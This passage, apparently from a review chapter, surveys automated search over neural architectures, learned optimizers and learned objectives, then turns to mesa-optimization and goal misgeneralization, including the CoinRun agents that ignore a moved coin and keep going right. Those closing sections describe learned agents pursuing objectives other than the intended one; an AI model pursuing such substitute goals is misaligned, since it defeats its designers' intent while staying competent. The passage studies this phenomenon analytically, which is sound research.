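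The search starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it picks a few at random, copies the best, makes a random change to the copy and removes the oldest program in the population. Even in a simplified version of the space, only about one random program in ten million could match a standard method at fitting linear data, and evolution was five times as efficient as random search. On nonlinear data, random search found no solution.

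In one experiment, the choice of tasks determined whether evolution produced a program that memorized an answer or one that could learn. A "teacher" network with random weights generated the correct answers for each task. When the search used a single task, evolution copied the teacher's weights directly into the program. When it used 100 tasks, each with a different teacher, no single stored answer would work, and evolution produced a two-layer neural network along with backpropagation, the standard way of computing its gradients.

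In a more realistic test, Real and colleagues used evolved programs to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and selected the program that did best on pairs the search had not used. It reached 84.06% accuracy on test data, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same total compute. It also beat that network on three other datasets. The network was a weak baseline by 2020 standards, and the search space could not express convolutions.

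People still shaped the design. Programs processed one example at a time and had no loops, which ruled out some known techniques. Evolved programs sometimes computed a setting such as the learning rate from an expression that happened to suit the search tasks, and the researchers had to find and replace these expressions by hand. People also chose the tasks and used accuracy as the score, as in earlier NAS.

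### Language models as designers

ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, uses language models to propose architectures and write the code for them. Its subject is linear attention, a family of designs in which the cost of processing a text grows in proportion to its length, instead of with the square of its length as in standard attention. The system starts from an existing design called DeltaNet. It ranks candidates by

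$$
\text{Fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\big]
$$

The first two terms measure improvement over the baseline in training loss and in benchmark accuracy. The S-shaped function σ keeps either from dominating. J is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of the design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. This rating made up a third of the score. A candidate also had to beat DeltaNet on both the measured and the judged criteria to advance, so the rating alone could eliminate it.

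The judge's influence grew during the run even though the formula stayed the same. On a standard S-curve, three equal steps of improvement starting from zero add about 0.23, 0.15 and 0.07, while each point on the judge's ten-point scale adds 0.11. Xu and colleagues intended this shift and take the steady rise in the judge's scores as evidence that the search moved toward more principled designs. The scores would also have risen if the proposals had only come to fit the judge's preferences. The researchers did anchor the scale by giving DeltaNet a 5 and a later version, Gated DeltaNet, a 10.

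ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on small models. About 150 of the successful candidates went on to a larger test, where 105 set new best results under the system's own evaluation. The researchers then trained five of these with 1.3 billion parameters. The best of the five beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points across 14 accuracy tests, nearly three times the margin by which Mamba2, a strong human design, beat it. These benchmark results don't depend on the judge. Averaged over all five models, the gain was 0.77 points on benchmarks used during the search and 0.29 on new ones. The drop suggests that part of the gain was specific to the familiar tests, although Xu and colleagues read the 0.29-point gain as evidence against overfitting. The five models also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory, even though the judge was supposed to reward efficiency.

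A system that can write any code also needs safeguards that a controller choosing filter sizes from a list doesn't. A language model has to predict each token from the ones before it, but a faulty layer can leak later tokens and make the loss misleadingly low. ASI-Arch discarded any candidate whose training loss was more than 10% below the baseline. In the larger test, it also changed later tokens and checked that the model's internal state at earlier positions stayed the same.

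Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system, using the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch's best benchmark score was 9.2% above the baseline, and OpenEvolve's was 6.2% above. But 37.4% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid result, compared with 8.3% of OpenEvolve's, so ASI-Arch's score is the best of about 45 candidates and OpenEvolve's is the best of about 10. Producing more working designs is an advantage, but it doesn't show that ASI-Arch's typical working design was better.

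Systems without a fixed search space still relied on human ideas. ASI-Arch drew on about 150 notes from some 100 research papers, and when Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each design idea, it attributed about half to those notes and a tenth to original invention. In a later trial, notes compiled by a language model worked about as well as the human selection, although each version was run only once. The underlying papers were still a source of human ideas. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe that language models tend to propose a narrow set of patterns from their training data. Their system uses an algorithm that favors diversity to set the broad direction of the search, and a language model to fill in the remaining details.

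Other systems from 2026 automate more of the setup. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) starts without a seed architecture or a hand-specified search space. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model tries out architectures, settles on a starting design and its training recipe, and builds a limited space for a conventional algorithm to search. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach of ASI-Arch to the preparation of training data and the design of training algorithms. These systems can search over the training recipe that Yang and colleagues found so influential, which makes it harder to tell whether a gain comes from the architecture.

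*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) made that comparison more cleanly. The search evaluated 63 candidates and selected the highest-scoring one. The researchers then trained it and three existing designs at about 1.3 billion parameters with the same budget, and the new design remained effective at that size.

### Which senses of "fixed" held

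The scoring rule stayed the same within each of the main searches, though ASI-Arch's fixed formula gave the model used as a judge more influence as the run went on. The design of the older systems also kept the search from tampering with the score. Zoph and Le's controller could only choose from a list, and AutoML-Zero's programs ran inside scoring code that they couldn't change. ASI-Arch had to rely on tests for leaks, which protect the score only against the kinds of leak they can detect. People set the entire scoring rule in the older systems. In ASI-Arch they set the formula, the benchmarks and the ends of the judge's scale, but the judge determined a third of each score.

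Validation accuracy was a good enough criterion for finding networks that also did well on test images. But it was a poor measure of the search methods, because researchers could report a higher number after improving the search space or the training recipe by hand.

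## The update rule: learned optimizers

The optimizer is the rule in a training recipe that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient. Adam, a widely used alternative, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients still move. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. People designed these rules by hand, but researchers have also trained neural networks to act as optimizers and used evolutionary search to find new rules.

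An optimizer is meant to lower a loss, and it is easy to use the same loss for every optimizer in a comparison. But someone also has to choose the networks and data to test them on, the length of the training runs, whether to measure training in steps or hours, and how much tuning each optimizer gets. These choices can change which optimizer performs best.

### A network that trains networks

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the hand-designed rule with a small neural network g that has its own parameters φ:

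$$
\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t\big(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi\big)
$$

θ stands for the weights of the network being trained and f for its loss. At each step, g receives the gradient and outputs the weight changes. It also keeps a memory between steps, so it can use earlier gradients, much as Adam does with its averages. The same small network, g, handles every weight separately, so it can train networks of different sizes.

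The optimizer's own training, or meta-training, is another nested problem. A program draws a task, lets the optimizer train a network on it for T steps, and then adjusts φ to lower the meta-loss:

$$
M(\phi) = \operatorname*{average}_{f}\Big( w_1 f(\theta_1) + w_2 f(\theta_2) + \cdots + w_T f(\theta_T) \Big)
$$

The average is over tasks, T is the horizon, and w_t sets how much the loss at step t counts. Someone who cares only about the finished network would set every w_t to zero except the last. But then only the final step provides information for training the optimizer, so Andrychowicz and colleagues set them all to 1. This made meta-training easier, but it also changed the test, because lowering the loss early now also counted toward the optimizer's score.

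The researchers trained one optimizer on 100-step runs of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. It beat hand-designed rules with tuned learning rates, and it kept its lead when the runs continued to 200 steps. It also worked on networks with twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer. It failed when they changed the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. The digits and the loss stayed the same, but the network now responded differently to changes in its weights.

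### Judging after 100 steps or 10,000

Suppose two update rules differ only in step size, and the loss has a steep part and a shallow part. Both rules remove most of the steep part within a few dozen steps, after which gradient noise keeps it at 0.20 with large steps and 0.02 with small ones. The shallow part starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.1% per step with large steps and 0.01% with small ones.

| Rule | Loss after 100 steps | Loss after 10,000 steps |
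|---|---|---|
| Large steps | 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10 | 0.00 + 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Small steps | 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01 | 0.37 + 0.02 = 0.39 |

After 100 steps, the small-step rule has the lower loss because noise affects it less. After 10,000 steps it has the higher loss, because it has removed less than two-thirds of the shallow part. A rule that took large steps for most of the run and small ones at the end would do better than either, with a final loss near 0.02.

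In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) analyzed a mathematical problem of this kind. The bias disappears if the gradients have no noise or if the loss is equally steep in all directions, but most neural network training meets neither condition. When they tuned learning rates for real networks over a horizon of 100 steps, the rates were several orders of magnitude too small. A longer horizon would reduce the bias, but meta-training can require thousands of training runs, and longer runs take more computation.

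### VeLO

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) scaled this approach up. For each block of weights in the network being trained, a larger recurrent network produces the parameters of a tiny one, which computes the change to each weight. The larger network's inputs include the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, so VeLO can learn its own schedule of step sizes.

A program generated the meta-training tasks by sampling a type of model, a dataset, a loss and an architecture. The models included image networks, language models and other learned optimizers. Metz and colleagues used the training loss at the end of each run as the meta-loss. To lower it, they tried small random changes to VeLO's parameters and moved toward those that reduced it. Meta-training took about four weeks and 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's machine learning chip).

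On a test set of 83 fairly small tasks, VeLO always trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same training loss. With one run per task, VeLO also beat NAdamW (a variant of AdamW) on over 85% of the tasks, even though NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials on each.

These tasks resembled the ones in meta-training, and Metz and colleagues also reported what happened further away:

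- VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer.
- Its advantage shrank as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in its meta-training. On a model of materials it did far better than the baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but from 200,000 its results became worse even in absolute terms.
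- It had trouble continuing a finished run, because meta-training had always started from random weights.
- In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

VeLO needs no tuning, but as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out, the user has to tell it at the start how many steps the run will take. This number matters because VeLO was meta-trained to minimize the final loss, so it can let the loss level off or even rise mid-run and then lower it sharply just before the end. A user who stops early gets a network whose loss VeLO was not trained to minimize.

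### Celo and its successors

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours in *Celo*. They trained an update rule, then froze it and trained a separate network to control the step size. Their meta-loss was the average loss over the run. Celo beat VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of tasks not used in meta-training, but this result depended on how they combined results across tasks into one score. Losses on different tasks have different scales, and a single failed run can dominate an average, so they used outlier-resistant measures from reinforcement learning.

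*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reduced meta-training to 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks, all classifying 8-by-8-pixel images. The resulting rule could train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its meta-training. Achieving this involved returning some of the design and tuning to people. Celo2 rescales its updates to a standard size, and the user chooses the learning rate and its schedule. It also uses AdamW for some of the weights and borrows a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that adjusts each matrix of weight changes as a whole to keep a few directions from dominating it.

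On a language model with 124 million parameters, the best version of Celo2 finished with a validation loss of 3.3559, Muon with 3.3564, and the default version of Celo2 with 3.3679. The best version differs from Muon only in that it feeds the output of its learned network into the step they share, while Muon feeds in a running average of gradients. The learned part therefore barely improved the final loss in this comparison, although Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run.

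*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) aims to make learned optimizers work over longer training runs. Meta-training usually starts every run from random weights, so it spends much of its compute on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. The paper's method saves the network at the lowest loss of a run and often starts the next run from there. Because late training is less stable, the optimizer begins by imitating a hand-designed one and gradually shifts to its own updates. Trained this way, Celo2 beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon won at 1.3 billion.

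A rule meta-trained over a short horizon can still work on long runs. The learned optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) was meta-trained over only 160 steps but still worked when training language models for 100,000 steps.

### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for an optimizer written as a short, human-readable program. They used the same kind of evolutionary search as AutoML-Zero, but started it from AdamW instead of empty programs and allowed 45 mathematical functions. They scored each candidate by validation accuracy or perplexity on small tasks that took at most 20 minutes on one TPU chip.

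Chen and colleagues included the kind of baseline that early architecture search often lacked. Their evolutionary search beat both random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, although each had four times as much compute. Even the best of more than two million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW.

The small tasks turned out to be an unreliable guide. In one run, performance on a task about 500 times larger began to decline after 15% of the search, while the search score kept rising. In another this happened only after 90%, and that run found a better optimizer. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline. They then simplified the winner, partly by hand, removing operations that made no difference to quality. The result was Lion:

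$$
\begin{aligned}
u_t &= \text{sign}\big(0.9\, m_{t-1} + 0.1\, g_t\big) \\
\theta_t &= \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,(u_t + \lambda\, \theta_{t-1}) \\
m_t &= 0.99\, m_{t-1} + 0.01\, g_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here g is the gradient, m is its running average, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The sign function keeps only the direction, so mixed gradients of 0.001 and 10 produce steps of the same size. Lion saves memory by storing one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two.

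Lion raised the accuracy of some image models by up to two percentage points over AdamW. On large language models trained on 300 billion tokens, it made no difference to perplexity but improved average results on language tasks. Chen and colleagues report that Lion's advantage is smaller when each training step uses few examples.

### AlgoPerf: time to a target

Researchers who proposed new optimizers usually chose their own tasks and tuned their own baselines. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argued that progress had stalled for lack of a convincing way to compare optimizers, and introduced the AlgoPerf benchmark. Each workload specifies a dataset, a model, a loss, a target score on validation data and a time limit. Entrants supply the training algorithm and can't change the model. The benchmark measures how long the algorithm takes to reach the target on fixed hardware.

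Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, reported the first competition, which drew 18 entries. Under the external tuning rules, an entrant specified a range of settings for all workloads, and the organizers tried five settings on each workload and kept the fastest. Under the self-tuning rules, time spent tuning counted as training time. The organizers also ran variants of some workloads. Some variants, for instance, used a different activation function, a change that had made the 2016 optimizer fail. An entry that failed on a variant lost its score on the original workload.

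For each entry, let ρ(τ) be the share of workloads that it trains within τ times the fastest entry's time. The final score is the average height of this curve:

$$
\text{Score} = \frac{1}{\tau_{\max} - 1} \int_{1}^{\tau_{\max}} \rho(\tau)\, d\tau
$$

The formula favors reliability. With τ_max = 4, an entry that is fastest on half of the workloads and fails the rest scores 0.5, while one that takes twice as long as the fastest on every workload scores 0.67.

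Distributed Shampoo, which like Muon treats weights as matrices, won under external tuning. It was about 28% faster on average than the NAdamW baseline, although it was the fastest on only two of the eight workloads. Schedule-Free AdamW, which uses no learning-rate schedule, won under self-tuning and was about 8% faster than the baseline there. These averages count a missed target as reached at the time limit. By that measure, an entry with valid times on only four workloads came third.

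The organizers later changed the hardware, added a language model and revised the time limits. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 self-tuning entries, including Muon and Lion but no learned network like VeLO or Celo2. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, and an entry whose settings made it practically the same as AdamW came second. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, one version of Muon rose from sixth place to first.

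### What happened to the claimed speed-ups

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined claims that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many of the papers making these claims used AdamW with settings copied from GPT-3, an earlier language model. Wen and colleagues showed that changing only the learning rate in those settings could make AdamW twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than a tuned AdamW.

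"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" compared 11 optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, it changed one setting at a time, kept the changes that helped, and repeated this until nothing improved. It ran the full procedure for several combinations of model size and data, and extrapolated the settings for the largest models. It measured speed-up as the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. No optimizer's speed-up exceeded 1.4. The speed-ups of the best ones, including Muon, fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved results on downstream tests. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster. It needed a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same value for both would have put one of them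 at a disadvantage.

The ranking here also depended on the training horizon. Loss curves crossed as the learning rate fell toward the end of training, so a comparison halfway through could pick the wrong winner. Muon was best with small and moderate amounts of data per parameter, but two other matrix-based optimizers overtook it at eight times the standard amount. A concurrent benchmark had ranked Muon lower, and Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to that benchmark's smaller batches, meaning fewer examples per training step.

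The default tuning in the comparisons for Celo2, a newer learned optimizer, tried seven learning rates up to 0.001, whereas Wen and colleagues' best rate for AdamW on a small language model was 0.008. The best rate depends on the setup, so the AdamW baseline wasn't necessarily weak, but a wider search would have made Celo2's advantage over it more convincing.

### What people still set

In all of this work, people chose the loss, the tasks, the horizon and the rules of comparison, and the search programs could not tamper with them. VeLO receives the training loss as an input but can only output weight changes, and Lion's candidate programs could only compute an update. The criterion still misled researchers when the tasks were too small, the runs too short or the baselines poorly tuned. They made it more valid with larger selection tasks, held-out variants and equal tuning, without having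 to change the loss that the networks were trained to lower.

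## The learning objective: meta-learning and discovered algorithms

The optimizers in the previous section lowered a loss that people had written. Other systems let a program change the objective that the inner loop trains on. The program can't compare candidate objectives by their training scores, because each one computes the score differently. To compare them, it needs a second objective that stays fixed.

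### Learning where to start

Meta-learning uses many tasks to improve how a system learns a new one. Learned optimizers are one form. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced another, MAML, which keeps ordinary gradient descent but learns the starting weights. For example, a hospital's network might have to adjust to each new scanner from 20 labeled scans. MAML looks for starting weights from which one or two gradient steps on those scans are enough.

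*Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning* (2019) writes the two updates, for tasks numbered i, as

$$
\begin{aligned}
\theta'_i &= \theta - \alpha \, \nabla_{\theta} L_i(\theta;\, D_i) \\
\theta &\leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_{\theta} \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i;\, D'_i)
\end{aligned}
$$

where α and η are step sizes. The program first adapts the weights to each task on a few examples, Dᵢ. It then tests the adapted weights on other examples from the same task, D′ᵢ, and moves the shared starting point θ so that this second loss falls. Starting weights can do badly on every task and still be the best choice, provided that one step repairs them. People supply the loss for each task, and neither update changes it.

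### A discount factor that learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game and receives rewards. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to raise the return:

$$
G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots
$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It partly reflects what people want and is partly a training aid. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) note in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that agents often learn better with a lower discount factor, especially early in training, even when people care about the long run. But a factor that is too low makes the agent shortsighted, so the three researchers let a program adjust it while the agent learns.

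Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait five steps for a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.8, waiting is worth 2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.66, so the agent takes the 1. With 0.9, waiting is worth 1.18, so the agent waits. The preference switches at about 0.87. A program adjusts this inner factor to increase an outer score that always uses 0.99, which values waiting at 1.90 and the immediate reward at 1. Agents usually choose actions probabilistically, so a slightly higher inner factor makes waiting slightly more likely, and each percentage point added to the probability of waiting adds 0.009 to the outer score. The program therefore raises the inner factor. If the outer score used 0.8 instead, the program would lower the inner factor, and the agent would learn to take the 1.

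To compute the adjustment, Xu and colleagues update the agent's weights θ on one stretch of play with the inner discount factor. They then score the new weights θ′ on a later stretch with a fixed reference factor. If J′ is that score, the inner factor's effect on it is

$$
\frac{dJ'}{d\gamma} = \frac{\partial J'}{\partial \theta'} \, \frac{d\theta'}{d\gamma}
$$

The inner discount factor, like the penalty in ridge regression, can affect the outer score only through the trained weights. If the program scored agents with the same discount factor it was adjusting, it could raise the value of waiting from 1.18 to 1.90 by changing the factor from 0.9 to 0.99, without any change in the agents' behavior.

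Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari video games. The table shows the median score as a percentage of human performance, for games that start from positions in human play.

| Agent | Discount or reference factor 0.99 | Discount or reference factor 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount factor | 144% | 212% |
| Learned discount factor | 233% | 268% |

Learning the factor helped in both columns. But Xu and colleagues had found the value of 0.995 by hand, and that change alone raised the ordinary agent's score by 68 points, compared with 89 points from learning the factor at the old value. With a different way of starting the games, the benefit of learning fell from 89 points to 18 once the ordinary agent used 0.995. As with the learned optimizers, part of the apparent gain came from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. The researchers write that the reference factor should ideally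 be a good proxy for the agent's true objective, and they chose a better proxy by looking at how well agents played.

Changing the objective during training also creates a problem, because the agent's estimates of future returns go out of date when the discount factor changes. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the agent the current factor as an input. Without that input, the agent with the learned factor scored 183%, below the ordinary agent's 212%. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) extended the method from single numbers to a neural network that computes the target of the agent's updates, and again used an outer loss to score the result.

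### Discovered reinforcement learning algorithms

In most hand-designed algorithms, the agent learns a value function, which estimates the return from each situation, and the algorithm uses it to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) instead used a neural network, called the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), to determine both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions.

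An agent trained with LPG outputs its action probabilities and a list of 30 numbers with no predefined meaning. After a short stretch of play, LPG processes the steps in reverse order. For each step, it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability of the action the agent took, and the agent's 30 numbers for the current and next situations. It returns a number for how much more or less likely that action should become and 30 target values for the list, and the agent adjusts its weights accordingly. Because LPG never receives the screen image or the list of possible actions, the same network can train agents in very different games.

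A program adjusts LPG's own weights, η, to solve

$$
\eta^{*} = \arg\max_{\eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0} [G]
$$

where G is the agent's expected return at the end of its training, averaged over environments ℰ and random starting weights θ₀. In practice the program looks only a limited number of updates ahead. It also adds terms that discourage extreme outputs, because meta-training was unstable without them. The environments were 15 toy problems. In some, the agent moved around a grid and collected objects worth 1 or −1. In others, its first action determined a reward that arrived only at the end.

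LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of these problems. The 30 numbers had come to carry information about future rewards, and a small network could recover the value function from them on new grids almost as accurately as from conventional estimates. LPG's meta-training included no Atari games, yet its agents reached superhuman scores in 14 of them, although A2C was still better overall. The researchers had to choose the learning rate and similar settings for the Atari games by hand.

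Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) scaled up the approach in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*. Their network defines the whole loss function for the agent's policy and predictions. A large population of agents shares the network, each in its own environment, and a program adjusts it in the direction that would improve their performance. Training on the 57 Atari games produced a learning rule called Disco57, which the researchers tested on two collections not used in its training, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training environments, which produced Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were not used to train either rule. The discovered rules beat or rivaled the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks. They also worked for agents with many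 more weights than those in meta-training, and they improved as the researchers added more varied and complex training environments.

The rewards in both projects came from the games, and the meta-network could not alter them. People chose the games, and their choice affected performance. Including problems with delayed rewards, for instance, considerably improved LPG's results on Atari. In 2020 Oh and colleagues expected this kind of work to shift research from writing algorithms to building good sets of environments. They also warned that a discovered algorithm could pick up unintended biases from those environments.

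### Reward functions written by a language model

Programs can also search over human-readable objectives. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compared several ways of meta-learning and suggested that many systems could benefit from a language model in the loop. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had already used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots.

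Robot tasks often come with a clear test of success that is a poor training signal. If a robot hand earns a point only when it has turned a cup by 180 degrees, random movements will almost never earn one. Engineers therefore write a shaped reward, which pays for partial progress. One that GPT-4 wrote for turning an object in a robot hand was

$$
R = 0.5 \times \text{orientation} + 0.3 \times \text{closeness} - 0.2 \times \text{spin}
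$$

The terms measure how closely the object's orientation matches the target, how close the fingertips are to the object, and how much the object's rotation speed exceeds a limit.

Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the environment's code without any existing reward, and asks for 16 reward functions. It trains a policy with each one and measures the policy with the benchmark's own task score, F. GPT-4 then receives the best reward and a summary of how F and each term of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. When the summary included only the values of F, results fell by 28.6% on one group of tasks. After five rounds, Eureka keeps the reward with the highest F. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, producing 400 candidates per task.

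Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalized scale. Some of the successful rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones, so GPT-4 was not just reproducing familiar designs. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Eureka because earlier researchers had tuned the training settings to suit the human rewards, but it was also somewhat unfair to the experts, who had probably tried far fewer than 400 versions.

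These results show that Eureka is good at raising F. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match what people want. In a test where a simulated humanoid learned to run, they replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments. They then showed videos to 20 people who did not know which agent was which. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, which ran somewhat slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

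### Another level above

These systems all have the same basic arrangement.

| System | What the program changes | What scores the change |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | Starting weights | Task loss after adaptation |
| Meta-gradients | Discount factor in the agent's return | Return at a reference discount factor |
| LPG and the Disco rules | What the agent predicts and how it learns | Performance in chosen environments |
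| Eureka | Reward code | The benchmark's task score |

Each of these systems added a level, but people still set the highest objective, and the programs below could not rewrite it. People did give up detailed control over what training rewards at each step. An engineer who writes a shaped reward knows what every term is for. Ma and colleagues could at least read the rewards GPT-4 wrote, whereas Oh and colleagues had to run experiments to find out what LPG's 30 numbers represented.

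The higher-level objective also tends to be less specific. In the two-handed robot tasks, F records only success or failure, so a gentle movement and a violent one can earn the same score. A program that writes the lower-level objective can specify whatever F leaves open. Researchers also did not always rely on the top-level formula alone. Xu and colleagues changed the reference factor after looking at game results, and Ma and colleagues asked people which gait they preferred.

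### Inner and outer objectives

All of these objectives are formulas or code outside the agent. A trained agent can also behave as if it had its own objective, which a fixed outer objective does not determine.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. The network it produces could be one too, for instance if it learned to compare plans before acting, and the paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Training selects the network by the base objective, but the network picks its actions by a mesa-objective. A mesa-optimizer arises because internal search happens to help with some other task, whereas developers build learned optimizers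 such as VeLO on purpose.

Alignment can therefore fail in two separate ways. Outer alignment means the base objective matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment means the mesa-objective matches the base objective. These terms don't correspond to the outer and inner loops, since either kind of alignment can fail in a single training run without an outer loop.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. Every door is red during training, so the reward doesn't distinguish "reach a door" from "reach something red." If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the agent might go to the doors, or it might skillfully navigate to the red objects. The reward function can't correct it at that point, because the finished network's actions depend only on its weights and what it observes.

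### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues built such a case with CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

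In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin next to the end wall. When they moved the coin to random positions, the agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents' abilities carried over to the new levels but their apparent goal did not.

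The reward for the coin was constant, protected and set by humans, and it matched exactly what the researchers wanted. But the evaluation criterion also includes the data, and on every training level an agent would have earned a perfect score whether its goal was "get the coin" or "go right".

Other games produced similar results:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, agents kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese.
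- An agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, in 102 trials.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where chests were twice as common as keys. When keys were twice as common as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless.

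Langosco and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the CoinRun agent, which had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the value of each situation. The critic gave high values near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers made the wall permeable to test whether the actor had the same apparent goal, in which case it would have stayed at the wall. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, although they shared most of their visual processing and had trained on the same reward.

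### Do these networks have goals?

An agent's behavior always fits more than one goal. Before the test with the permeable wall, "go right" and "go to the wall" explained the CoinRun results equally well, and further tests might divide "go right" into several possible goals. Langosco and colleagues accept this and argue only that a plausible substitute goal exists. The disagreement between actor and critic is another reason for caution, since it suggests the network as a whole may not have had a single goal.

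A goal inferred from behavior also doesn't show that a network is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap trivially has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. It holds water in because a person designed it to, and it runs no search of its own. Similarly, the CoinRun agent may have learned a collection of reflexes for running right and jumping over things. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

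They propose a formal test that avoids looking inside the network. It compares how probable a path τ would be if it came from something pursuing a goal, p_agt(τ), with how probable it would be from a device that follows fixed responses to what it observes, p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

$$
p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)
$$

On a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability that paths leading reliably to the goal's old location came from an agent. It gave 7% for paths that were random until they met a memorized route. The researchers had constructed these paths themselves. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments, and it requires a list of possible goals, with a probability for each, before the test begins.

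A more skeptical reading is that CoinRun shows an ordinary failure on unfamiliar data, like that of an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them. Langosco and colleagues agree that the causes are similar but argue that the consequences can differ. An agent that becomes incompetent may cause accidents, while one that remains competent can use its skills to reach states nobody wanted. Whether or not "goal" is the right word, the result matters for the question of what stays fixed, because a perfect score on a correct reward did not predict what the agent would do once the coin moved.

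### Varying the training levels

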